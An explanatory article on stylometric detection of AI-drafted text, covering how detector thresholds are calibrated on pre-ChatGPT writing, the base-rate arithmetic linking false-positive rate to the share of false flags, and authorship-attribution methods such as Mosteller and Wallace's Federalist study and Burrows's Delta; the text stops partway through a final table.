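# Stylometric detection of AI-drafted text: how many flags are false when the threshold is set on pre-AI writing

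## What does it mean to set a detector's threshold on pre-AI text?

A stylometric detector is a program that uses writing style to predict whether a language model drafted a text. It measures features such as how much sentence length varies and how often certain words appear, combines the measurements into a score, and flags the text when the score passes a threshold. Researchers have used detectors of this and related kinds to estimate how much AI-written prose has entered court filings, scientific journals, newspapers, university applications and the web. Some flags are wrong, and how many depends heavily on the threshold.

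Many of these studies set the threshold using documents from before language models were in common use, all of which they treat as human. They pick a cutoff that flags only a small, known share of these documents, often 1%, and apply the same cutoff to newer ones. The older collection is the pre-AI baseline, and the cutoff is a baseline-calibrated threshold.

### From score to flag

A detector's score can be quite simple. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) measured three things in complaints that people without lawyers had filed in US federal courts: the spread of sentence lengths, the density of words that language models overuse, and the variety of vocabulary. It ranked the complaints on each measure and flagged those whose average rank passed the 75th percentile. Other detectors also produce a number, but they get it from a trained classifier, or from a language model that gauges how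 predictable the text is, rather than from hand-picked measures.

Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a score of "98% AI-generated" could mean the chance that AI wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks AI-like. A threshold avoids this ambiguity by turning the score into a yes or a no, and anyone with labelled texts can then measure the error rates.

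To set the threshold, researchers score a large set of human documents and put the cutoff where only the top 1% score above it. *IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector for AI-generated ideas in long-form writing, did this with 80,000 human documents. The detector therefore flags 1% of human text of that kind, a rate the researchers chose when they set the threshold.

Some studies instead keep the detector maker's threshold and check it on old documents. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a commercial detector on 800 federal complaints from before the spread of AI and got one flag. This kind of check is a placebo test, which runs the method on a period when the true share of AI text was near zero, to see what it wrongly reports.

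A stricter threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more machine-drafted text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose first setting a "policy cap", the highest error rate the detector's user will tolerate, and then comparing detectors under that cap. Their example of a strict cap allows false flags on at most 0.5% of human texts.

### A thousand documents

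Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them drafted by language models. The journal's detector flags 1% of human-written text and catches 70% of machine-drafted text. These figures are invented but realistic. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open detector's threshold to flag 1% of human benchmark text and found that it caught 72% of the fully AI-generated English texts in another benchmark. Each manuscript has one of four outcomes.

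| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-drafted | 70 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Human-written | 9 (false positives) | 891 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 79 | 921 | 1,000 |

Five quantities describe the table.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | prevalence | share of all documents that are machine-drafted | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
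| α | false-positive rate | share of human-written documents that the detector flags | 9 of 900, or 1% |
| β | sensitivity | share of machine-drafted documents that the detector flags | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| q | flagged share | share of all documents that the detector flags | 79 of 1,000, or 7.9% |
| φ | false-positive share | share of flagged documents that are human-written | 9 of 79, or 11.4% |

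(Statistics textbooks often use β for the share of cases a test misses. Here it stands for the share it catches.)

People confuse the false-positive rate (α) with the false-positive share (φ) because both fractions have the same numerator, the nine human-written manuscripts that the detector flagged. The rate divides them by all 900 manuscripts that people wrote, and the share divides them by all 79 that the detector flagged. An author who wrote her own paper therefore has a 1% chance of being flagged. For an editor who knows only that a paper was flagged, the chance that a person wrote it is about 11%.

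If the same journal runs the same detector on 1,000 manuscripts from 2019, all written by people, the detector flags about ten, and every flag is false. The false-positive rate is still 1%, but the false-positive share (φ) is 100%. As machine-drafted text becomes more common, φ falls, even though the detector hasn't changed.

Studies often subtract the flagged share in the baseline from the flagged share now to get the net flagged share, which in this example is 7.9% minus 1%, or 6.9%. This is below the true share of 10% mainly because the detector missed 30 manuscripts. In Cohen-Sasson's study, the net share was 13.9% of the complaints that people had drafted freely rather than on a court's template.

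Real writing does not always fit one of the table's two rows. Below, machine-drafted text means text whose wording came wholly or largely from a language model, and AI-edited text means human text that a model revised. Researchers draw this line in different places. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no consistent definition of what detectors are supposed to detect. Visokay and colleagues group AI-edited pages with generated ones, so by their definition a flag on an AI-edited page is correct. The same flag could be a mistake for a court or a teacher who cares only about drafting.

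### Why monitors cannot check the flags

Someone monitoring a real journal sees only the bottom row of the first table, with 79 manuscripts flagged and 921 not. Filling in the other two rows requires ground truth, a reliable record of how each manuscript was written. Without it, many combinations of correct and false flags could produce the same bottom row. For example, if models had drafted 200 of the manuscripts and the detector caught only 71 of those, the remaining 800 would add eight false flags, and the total would again be 79.

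Authors' own disclosures are little help in identifying AI-drafted papers, because few authors disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the methods and acknowledgment sections of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76, about 0.1%, that disclosed AI writing help. Yet some 70% of the journals they surveyed had AI policies, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosure statements in 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025, but most came from one publisher's practice of asking for them, so the figure largely reflects which authors were asked.

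In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) read 200 articles that a detector had flagged and found a disclosure of AI use in seven.

Courts have also struggled to get people to disclose AI use. Canada's Federal Court told litigants in late 2023 to declare AI use in their submissions. Its chief justice, Paul Crampton, said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 did so, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. He told Law360 Canada, in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, that when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands. A show of hands is weak evidence of AI use in filings, since lawyers may use AI for other work, but unlike the newspaper audit, it does not depend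 on a detector. The United States has no uniform duty to disclose. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) describes orders that vary from judge to judge, some requiring disclosure and some banning AI outright.

Disclosure of AI use is common at some conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and in 40% of papers at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. These statements would still make poor labels for a detector. 95 ICLR submissions contained the same statement word for word, which suggests that authors had copied it rather than described what they did. Authors who disclose also tend to admit the milder uses. In a small sample that *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly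 writing* (2025) discusses, around 80% of disclosures concerned proofreading and editing, and about 3.5% concerned generating text. So a disclosure usually marks a paper as AI-edited at most, and we can infer very little from a missing one.

A signed denial may not be much more informative. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied a US master's program that required applicants from 2023 on to attest that they had not used generative AI. For 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle, a commercial detector still classified at least one essay as AI-written with high confidence. It flagged virtually no applicants from the three cycles before ChatGPT.

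### Why November 2022

A researcher who needs text known to be human can no longer collect recent writing from the web and assume that most of it is human. In *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center reports on a detector run over 490,000 English-language pages. It found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the pages in the July 2026 sample with a known publication date after ChatGPT's release. The same problem led Robyn Speer to stop updating wordfreq, a widely used database of word frequencies. "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans," Speer wrote in a note quoted in Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*.

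Calibrating on text that includes machine-drafted work would set the threshold too high. If the journal's editors believed all 1,000 manuscripts were human-written and set the cutoff to flag the top 1%, the ten flagged manuscripts would mostly be machine-drafted. With the cutoff that high, the detector would miss nearly all machine-drafted text from then on.

Older text avoids the problem, and OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is a convenient cutoff. GPT-3 appeared in June 2020, but comparatively few people wrote with it. Cohen-Sasson uses the exact release date, while other researchers leave a margin. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale used manuscripts that cancer journals received from 2021 through September 2022, and their detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts. Visokay and colleagues stop at the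 end of 2021. Isley and colleagues could count the whole 2022 admissions cycle as pre-AI because ChatGPT came out one day before the application deadline.

These baselines may still contain a little machine text. Visokay and colleagues count any of it as a false positive, which overstates α and so lowers their estimate of AI use. To look for it, they also ran a second, commercial detector on 20,100 of their pre-2022 pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 pages that their main detector had flagged. The main detector's flags on old pages therefore look like errors rather than early AI text.

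### What the method assumes

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, offer a compact example of the whole procedure. They took 2,965 English Wikipedia articles from before March 2022, when GPT-3.5 was released, and set the thresholds of two detectors to flag about 1% of them. Then they ran both detectors on 2,909 articles created in August 2024. One flagged 156, or 5.4%. Subtracting the 1% gave them a lower bound of 4.4% on the share of new articles with significant AI-generated content. (The subtraction may be slightly generous: the paper counts 39 flagged old articles for one detector, which is 1.3%.)

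Brooks and colleagues used the old articles to estimate only α. They did not try to estimate β, because that would have meant generating AI-written articles and guessing which models and prompts Wikipedia's editors use and how much they rewrite the output. A monitor in this position observes q, takes α from pre-AI text, and has to infer π and φ.

Borrowing α is valid only if text written without AI today crosses the threshold as often as the baseline text did. Drift is a change over time in human or machine writing that alters a detector's error rates. Suppose human style had drifted until the journal's detector flagged 2% of human manuscripts instead of 1%. It would then flag 18 of the 900, the total number of flags would rise from 79 to 88, and about a fifth of all flags would be false. An editor who still assumed the 1% rate would attribute the nine extra flags to more AI use.

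The baseline must also come from the same kind of source as the documents under study, because a threshold that suits one genre or length may not suit another. Visokay and colleagues found that a cutoff that flagged 1% of human benchmark text flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. They therefore estimated error rates from old pages in the same web archive, separately by language, length and type of site. Cohen-Sasson likewise separated complaints written on court templates from freely drafted ones, because template wording can hide the drafter's style. Brooks and colleagues faced a subtler mismatch, because their old Wikipedia articles had been edited for years while the new ones had only just appeared.

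## How does authorship attribution recognise machine-drafted text?

Authorship attribution is the study of who wrote an anonymous or disputed text. Researchers compare the text with writing by known authors, looking for habits that differ between authors but stay fairly stable within each author's work. Stylometric detectors use methods from this field and treat a language model as one of the authors.

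### The Federalist Papers

The classic case in authorship attribution is *The Federalist*, 77 newspaper essays published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians credit 43 to Alexander Hamilton, 14 to James Madison and five to John Jay, and count three as joint work. Hamilton and Madison both had a claim to the other twelve. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to settle the dispute by counting words.

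Mosteller and Wallace distinguished Hamilton from Madison mainly by their function words, the grammatical words such as "by", "to" and "from" that writers need whatever their topic. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. Words like "war" did not help, because either man would use them often in an essay on the armed forces and rarely in one on voting. Sentence length did not help either, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59.

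In the simpler of their two analyses, they took 98 pieces of known authorship and used about half of them to choose 20 words and give each a weight. Each piece's score was the sum of its weighted word rates. They then scored the other half, which they called the calibrating set. The two authors' average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart in the half used to choose the words, but only 4.5 apart in the calibrating set. The words most closely tied to subject matter lost most of their ability to distinguish the two authors. A modern detector can also perform better on its training texts than on new ones, so a pre-AI baseline should consist of documents the detector has not seen.

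Mosteller and Wallace's main analysis used Bayes' theorem, which combines new evidence with a reader's starting odds. They illustrate it with the word "also". In their example, Madison uses the word 0.5 times per thousand words and Hamilton 0.25, so four uses in a 2,000-word essay are about ten times as likely if Madison wrote it. A reader who began with even odds should then favour Madison by about ten to one, but a reader who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour Hamilton by about 100 to 1. For the same reason, the share of a detector's flags that are false depends on how common AI-drafted text is. The combined evidence from many words can outweigh most starting opinions, and Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all twelve essays.

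### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 John Burrows proposed a simpler measure, called Delta, which is still a standard tool. It is a distance between two texts, based on how often each uses the most frequent words in a collection. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, give the formula, which in slightly different notation is:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |z(A) − z(B)|, where z = (p − μ) / σ

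The sum runs over n words. For each word, p is its rate in the text, μ is its average rate across the collection, and σ is the standard deviation of that rate. The z-score is how many standard deviations the word's rate in the text is above or below the average. Delta is the average gap between the two texts' z-scores.

Subtracting one z-score from the other cancels μ, so the gap between them is the difference in rates divided by σ. If most writers use a word at nearly the same rate, σ is small, and even a modest difference in rates produces a large gap.

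The calculation below uses three words, with rates given per thousand words of text. Hamilton's and Madison's rates are rough averages from Mosteller and Wallace's counts. The disputed text and the standard deviations are invented.

| Word | σ | Hamilton | Madison | Disputed text | Gap to Hamilton | Gap to Madison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upon | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.00 | 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.40 |
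| by | 4 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1.00 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| to | 6 | 41 | 35 | 38 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 |
| Delta (average gap) | | | | | 0.83 | 0.38 |

The disputed text is closer to Madison overall because "upon" and "by" both point to him, while "to" favours neither man. Real studies use many more words. Pronin and Kazartsev got their best results with 500 to 2,000 words, using two variants of Delta. One of these, Cosine Delta, compares the overall pattern of the two sets of z-scores instead of adding up the gaps between them.

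Delta needs fairly long texts, because most words are rare. At Hamilton's rate, "upon" should appear about six times in 2,000 words. If its uses are spread at random, the chance that it never appears is about 0.25%, so its absence is good evidence against Hamilton. In a passage of 244 words, the chance is nearly 50%, so its absence is very weak evidence. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how language models rewrite personal narratives, left word-based Delta out of its main analysis because its samples averaged only 244 words.

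### Choosing, rejecting and verifying

Delta is usually used to choose among known candidates, with the smallest distance indicating the most likely author, as in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026). This is sensible if the true author is certain to be on the list. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (Janicijevic, 2026) reports that Koppel, Schler and Argamon, in a 2009 survey, judged this task broadly solved where there is plenty of text, but found it harder with very short texts, changes of genre, and lists that might not include the author.

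When the list of candidates is incomplete, the method must be able to reject all of them. Suppose the disputed text was by a third person, who never wrote "upon" and used "by" 3 times and "to" 53 times per thousand words. Its Delta would be 1.50 from Hamilton and 1.78 from Madison. Both distances are large, but the usual rule would name Hamilton because his is smaller. To avoid this, a researcher has to set a maximum distance beyond which the method names nobody.

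Mosteller and Wallace made a check of this kind by asking how unusual each essay's score would be if Hamilton had written it, and separately if Madison had. Essay 20, one of the three joint essays, was unusual for both, which a method that only picked the nearer author would have missed. A score that far from the author's norm had a chance of about 2.1% if Hamilton wrote the essay and 1.5% if Madison did.

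Verification means deciding whether two texts share an author, without a list of candidates. A teacher does this when comparing an essay with a student's earlier work. Verification also requires a cutoff on the distance between the texts, and every cutoff will wrongly match some texts by different authors and miss some by the same author.

### Why "everyone else" is the hard class

AI detection assigns a text to either "the machine" or everyone else. Neither is really a single author, so this may not be the easiest of these tasks, even though it looks like a choice between two authors.

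Language models differ from one another in style. Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, trained classifiers that distinguished GPT-4 from LLaMa 2 with 99% accuracy, but LLaMa 2 from Orca with only 77%. Still, researchers can generate as much text as they like, on any topic, from any model they can access.

A detector's human examples come from whichever writers its makers collected, and people vary a great deal. In Przystalski and colleagues' data, average sentence length was similar in Wikipedia extracts (24.0 words) and GPT-4's versions (22.3 words), but it varied about twice as much among the Wikipedia extracts, with a standard deviation of 5.5 words compared with 2.6 for GPT-4. Because human writing varies, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures a model's departure from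 human style against the normal difference between two consecutive passages of human writing.

False flags come from the people whose style is closest to the machine's. We can know the average human style well without knowing how many such people there are. A writer unlike any in the training data poses the same problem as the third person in the Delta example, because a two-way classifier must label the text either "human" or "machine" and may get it wrong.

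Setting the threshold on a pre-AI baseline avoids part of this problem. The researcher only has to measure how often the writers in one source cross the threshold, not describe human style in general. That rate is still an average, though, and error rates can differ widely between writers.

A detector can produce many false flags when nobody limits them in advance. In 2025, PAN, a series of contests in text analysis, included a task called "Generative AI Authorship Verification", although entrants only had to label each text human or machine. *StylOch at PAN* (Ochab, Matias and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry trained on more than 560,000 texts. The entry flagged 13.1% of human texts and missed 20.1% of machine texts, averaged over the contest's test collections. Even the best entry flagged 9.4% and missed 10.8%. The contest ranked entries on a mix of accuracy measures and did not hold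 them to a fixed false-positive rate. At 13.1%, the journal with 900 human-written manuscripts would get about 118 false flags instead of nine.

### The features

These are the main features that stylometric detectors use.

| Feature | What the program measures | A common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Function words | rates of words such as "of", "by" and "which" | unreliable in short texts |
| Character n-grams | rates of short runs of characters, such as "ing" | pick up topic as well as style |
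| Part-of-speech n-grams | rates of grammatical sequences, such as adjective then noun | depend on software that labels each word's grammar |
| Lexical diversity | distinct words as a share of all words | falls as texts get longer |
| Entropy | how evenly the text uses its vocabulary | rises as texts get longer |
| Sentence-length variation | spread of sentence lengths within a text | differs by genre |
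| Marker words | rates of words that one author or model overuses | change from model to model |

Character n-grams capture both word endings and small words. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) maps texts by their three-character sequences and checks whether something else, such as text length or sentiment, explains the resulting groups. Part-of-speech n-grams record only the grammatical roles of words. Ochab and colleagues counted sequences of up to four roles.

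The usual measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total. "The court held that the court had erred" has eight words, six of them distinct, so its ratio is 0.75. In a longer text, words like "the" and "court" would recur more often, and the ratio would fall even if the style stayed the same. The moving-average type-token ratio avoids this problem. The program calculates the ratio inside a window of fixed length, say 100 words, moves the window along one word at a time, and averages the results. Long and short texts can then be compared, provided both are longer than the window.

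Entropy uses the same word counts. If p is a word's share of the text, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the distinct words. In the example, "the" and "court" each make up a quarter of the text and the other four words make up an eighth each, so the entropy is 2.5 bits. Eight different words would give 3 bits, the maximum for an eight-word text.

The evidence is mixed on whether machine text has a narrower or wider vocabulary than human text. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) cites studies that found lower lexical diversity in AI text than in expert human writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) found higher diversity in AI text across five kinds of writing. Which has the higher diversity may depend on the model and on the human writing used for comparison, so a detector built for one source could give wrong results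 on another.

Authorship attribution has used marker words since the *Federalist* study. Time's *Madison's Avenue*, reporting on that work, gave "whilst" and "upon" as examples. For machine-drafted text, the equivalents are words that language models favour. Przystalski and colleagues found that GPT-4 overused "significant", "notable" and "despite" in its encyclopedia entries. In Shan and colleagues' data, "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, while "hence" was about a sixth as common.

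### Perplexity and neural classifiers

Perplexity methods measure how well a language model predicts each word of the text from the words before it. If the model gave every word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity would be 10. Machine-drafted text tends to have low perplexity, because language models favour likely words.

A text can draw evenly on a wide vocabulary, which gives it high entropy, and still be easy to predict word by word, because entropy ignores word order. If we shuffled the words on a page, its entropy would stay the same but its perplexity would rise sharply.

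Neural classifiers learn from the raw text of many labelled examples. They often do better on text like their training data than methods that use a short list of features. However, it is harder to find out why they flagged a particular document than it is with Delta or a type-token ratio, where anyone can check the arithmetic.

Przystalski and colleagues also tried two commercial detectors on samples of 100 texts. GPTZero recognised between 93% and 100% of the texts from each language model, while HIX recognised at most 5%. Neither flagged any of the 100 human texts, but this is weak evidence of HIX's accuracy because it flagged so few texts of any kind.

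Calibration on a pre-AI baseline works the same way for all three kinds of detector, since it needs only a score.

### Fourteen features and eight models

In a recent test of stylometric features, Shan and colleagues collected about 5,000 human texts in equal numbers from Wikipedia, WikiHow, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. They then had eight open-weight language models write about 40,000 texts of the same kinds.

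The researchers measured 14 features of every text, including lexical diversity, entropy, text length, average sentence length, punctuation, two readability scores, the share of long words and the depth of the most complex sentence. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, then labelled each text human or machine. They trained it on 80% of a sample with equal numbers of human and machine texts, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this ten times.

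| Texts in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All models, all five kinds of writing | 91.7% |
| One kind of writing at a time | 92.6% to 95.8% |
| One model at a time, seven of the eight | 92.5% to 99.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.5% |

(Guessing would score 50%.)

The classifier relied most on lexical diversity and entropy. Lexical diversity was about two standard deviations higher in machine text than in human text, and entropy was about one higher. To measure how much the classifier relied on each feature, the researchers scrambled that feature's values and retrained it. Lexical diversity was among the five most important features in 13 of the 14 tests, and entropy in 12.

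Since both depend on length, the result could have come from machine texts being longer or shorter than human ones. Shan and colleagues checked this by dividing the texts into four groups by length and training a separate classifier on each. Accuracy stayed between 90% and 95%, and lexical diversity was the top feature in every group.

The exception was GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's larger open-weight model and the largest of the eight. Scrambling lexical diversity, the feature that identified text from the other seven models, made practically no difference to accuracy on its texts. The most useful feature for this model was what the paper calls burstiness, or how unevenly a text repeats its words. (Elsewhere, the term often refers to variation in sentence length.)

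Two proprietary models were also hard to detect, with accuracy of 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. These tests were smaller, so the comparison is uncertain. In another side experiment, with 1,000 prompts, the classifier's accuracy on Llama 8B was only 80.7%, compared with 97.8% in the main test. The set-up may therefore explain some of the drop for the proprietary models. However, there are other signs that detectors lose accuracy on new models, and all of these models are well behind the best ones now in use.

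A monitor needs to know what share of machine-drafted texts a detector catches at a low false-positive rate, which accuracy on a balanced sample doesn't measure. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, the 14 features caught 80.1% of the machine-drafted ones. EditLens, a neural detector designed to measure how much a model has edited a text, caught 98.7% at the same false-positive rate. The test set had 1,000 human texts, so the threshold depended on only ten of them and might have moved noticeably with a different thousand. The machine texts were unrevised answers to set prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia article of at least 250 words, whereas people who submit AI text often rework it first.

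### AI editing leaves a different trace

Shan and colleagues then had three of the models edit 1,000 of the human texts, using 31 instructions that ranged from fixing the grammar to paraphrasing the whole text. This produced more than 273,000 edited versions.

Machine-drafted text had higher lexical diversity and entropy, but editing raised diversity only slightly and lowered entropy, so edited text did not look like a weaker form of machine-drafted text. The biggest effect the paper reports is a steep fall in lexical density, the share of words that carry content rather than grammar. But its breakdowns by type of edit and kind of writing mostly show lexical density rising.

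A classifier trained to sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated misclassified 31.9% of the edited texts as human and 5.5% as generated. At a 1% false-positive rate, a classifier trained to detect editing identified 17.5% of edited texts, while EditLens identified 76%.

A study like Visokay and colleagues', which counts AI-edited pages as AI use, would therefore miss many cases if it relied on these features. But edited text does not always stay so close to its original. In *Voice Under Revision*, models rewrote whole narratives, and the researchers could not match more than 85% of the results to their sources by style, even with the model that preserved style best.

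### Ten sentences at a time

Stylometry has traditionally needed long texts, but Przystalski and colleagues got good results from extracts of about ten sentences. They took the openings of about 2,400 Wikipedia articles and had six language models describe the same subjects. They drew many of the human texts from a March 2022 snapshot of Wikipedia to keep out machine-written text.

A classifier using 196 ready-made features distinguished Wikipedia text from GPT-4 text with 94% accuracy. Its accuracy rose to 98% when it used the frequencies of words and grammatical patterns instead. It worked on short extracts because it was trained on thousands of them. Each extract contains little evidence, but together they give a detailed picture of how Wikipedia editors and GPT-4 write about encyclopedia subjects.

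Some of what the classifier learned was specific to encyclopedias. Wikipedia's human writers used more dates and proper names than GPT-4 did, and the classifier treated these as signs of human writing, but a person writing a cover letter has little reason to include either. The researchers also tried their method on an older benchmark, in which detectors are trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents and then tested on news and reviews. The method had been right 98% of the time on Wikipedia, but here it scored 0.54 on F1, a measure that combines missed texts and false flags and equals 1 for a perfect detector. A basic logistic regression scored 0.66 and the best entry 0.81.

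### Delta as a detector

In *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, O'Sullivan (2024) applied Delta to short stories by people and by language models. The two sets of stories formed clearly distinct groups.

Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, tested it on a harder task, using Russian diaries and models that imitated them. Some models received two entries by the writer Mikhail Prishvin as examples, and others had extra training on real diaries. The researchers assembled eleven sets of text, three human and eight synthetic, cut each to 6,000 words and punctuation marks, and used a clustering program to group them by distance. They scored the grouping on an index where 1 means a perfect match with the true categories and 0 means no better than chance.

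Burrows's original Delta scored 0.53. Cosine Delta scored 0.12 with single words but 0.70 with three-word sequences, which capture the connecting phrases that were hard for models to imitate. A neural classifier scored 0.28. The original Delta could not distinguish Prishvin's own writing from the output of one of the models trained on his diaries, even though much of that output was close to nonsense.

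The score of 0.70 is promising, but it is the best result from several versions tried on only eleven sets of text. Delta also used 6,000 words from each source, whereas a monitor usually has to judge one document at a time. O'Sullivan similarly says in University College Cork's *New study reveals that AI cannot fully write like a human* that stylometry can show broad patterns in large bodies of text but "has no place in judging authorship in education". Neither Delta study set a threshold on single documents, so we don't know how many human writers Delta would wrongly flag.

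## What share of flags should be false as AI use rises?

A detector flags a share β of the machine-drafted texts, which make up π of the collection, and a share α of the rest. The flagged share and the false-positive share are therefore

q = πβ + (1 − π)α

φ = (1 − π)α / q

For the journal with 1,000 manuscripts, these give 7.9% and 11.4%, as before.

### One threshold, six levels of AI use

Suppose a better detector still flags 1% of human-written texts but catches 90% of machine-drafted ones. The table shows how it would classify 100,000 texts as AI use rises.

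| Prevalence (π) | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged share (q) | False-positive share (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 1.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 1.9% | 52% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 950 | 5.5% | 17% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 9.9% | 9% |
| 25% | 22,500 | 750 | 23.3% | 3% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 45.5% | 1% |

From the first row to the last, the number of false flags halves and the number of correct flags grows 500-fold. The threshold stays the same, so people who write their own texts have a 1% chance of being flagged in every row. But someone who sees only the flag should conclude that a person probably wrote the text in the first row, and that a model almost certainly drafted it in the last. Half of all flags are false when π equals α / (α + β), which is about 1.1% for this detector.

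Schnell considers a weaker detector that catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Only about 16% of its flags are right when 1% of essays are AI-generated, but 95% are right when half are. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to pictures in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*. Using the error rates from the table above, they find that about 48% of flagged items would be synthetic if 1% of all items were. They warn that accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in use.

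Dividing false flags by correct flags separates the detector from the collection:

φ / (1 − φ) = (α / β) × (1 − π) / π

Only the first factor depends on the detector. Halving α halves the number of false flags per correct flag, whereas raising β from 90% to 100% reduces it by only a tenth. So a detector that misses more can still be right in a larger share of its flags. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found this with tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% and wrongly flagged 15%. If 2% of references are fabricated, about 16% of Gemini's flags are correct, the highest share among the independent tools, compared with about 11% of Claude's. Both percentages change with the share of references that are fabricated, but Gemini's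 stays higher.

### An older version of the problem

The same problem arises in intrusion detection, where programs search a computer system's logs for signs of attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small installation that might produce a million log records a day and suffer two attacks, each leaving traces in ten records. Twenty of the million records would therefore be relevant, so π would be 0.002%.

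The false-alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limited these programs. Even a program that caught every one of those records would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, if it caught only 70% of the records, 58% of its alarms would be real. If the false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that staff would have stopped paying attention by then.

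Axelsson doubted that attacks would become a larger share of computer activity, because faster computers would produce more log records without attracting as many more attacks. Attacks would have to reach about 30% of activity to make a difference. By contrast, AI text has become more common. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. At that level, a detector that actually flagged only 1% of human text would be right about most of its flags, even with mediocre sensitivity.

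### A ceiling on false flags when sensitivity is unknown

A monitor can't tell which row of the first table applies, because each row assumes a value of π, which is unknown. But q and α are enough to set an upper bound on φ, even without knowing β.

If a detector that flags 1% of human writing flags 50 of 1,000 new texts, at most about 20% of those flags are false, because it would flag only about ten texts even if people had written all 1,000. In general, this ceiling is α / q, where α is the share of human writing the detector flags and q is the share of all new texts it flags.

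The figure of ten false flags out of 50 is slightly too high because it assumes that people wrote all 1,000 texts. If only ten flags are false, models drafted the other 40 flagged texts. The number of human-written texts is highest if people wrote all 950 unflagged texts. Those 950 would be 99% of the human-written texts, so the total would be 950 / 0.99, or about 960. About 9.6 of these would be flagged, which is 19% of the 50 flags.

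The general version uses only the fact that β cannot exceed 1. Setting β = 1 in the equation for q gives

q ≤ π + (1 − π)α

and rearranging this gives

1 − π ≤ (1 − q) / (1 − α)

Putting that limit on human writing into the formula for φ gives the ceiling:

φ ≤ α(1 − q) / (q(1 − α))

With α = 1% and q = 5%, this is (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.99), or 19%.

In the Wikipedia study by Brooks and colleagues, one detector flagged 156 new articles. If its false-positive rate was still 1%, at most 18% of those flags, or about 28, were false, and at least about 128 were correct. These limits don't depend on how many AI-written articles the detector missed.

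### Why lower sensitivity implies fewer false flags

If we do have a figure for β, we can replace the ceiling with an exact value. Solving the equation for q gives 1 − π = (β − q) / (β − α), and therefore

φ = α(β − q) / (q(β − α))

When q is above α, this expression falls as β falls, so for a given number of flags, a less sensitive detector implies fewer false ones. The next table shows this for the 1,000 texts with 50 flags and α = 1%.

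| If sensitivity (β) is | Prevalence (π) must be | Machine-drafted texts missed | False flags among the 50 | False-positive share (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
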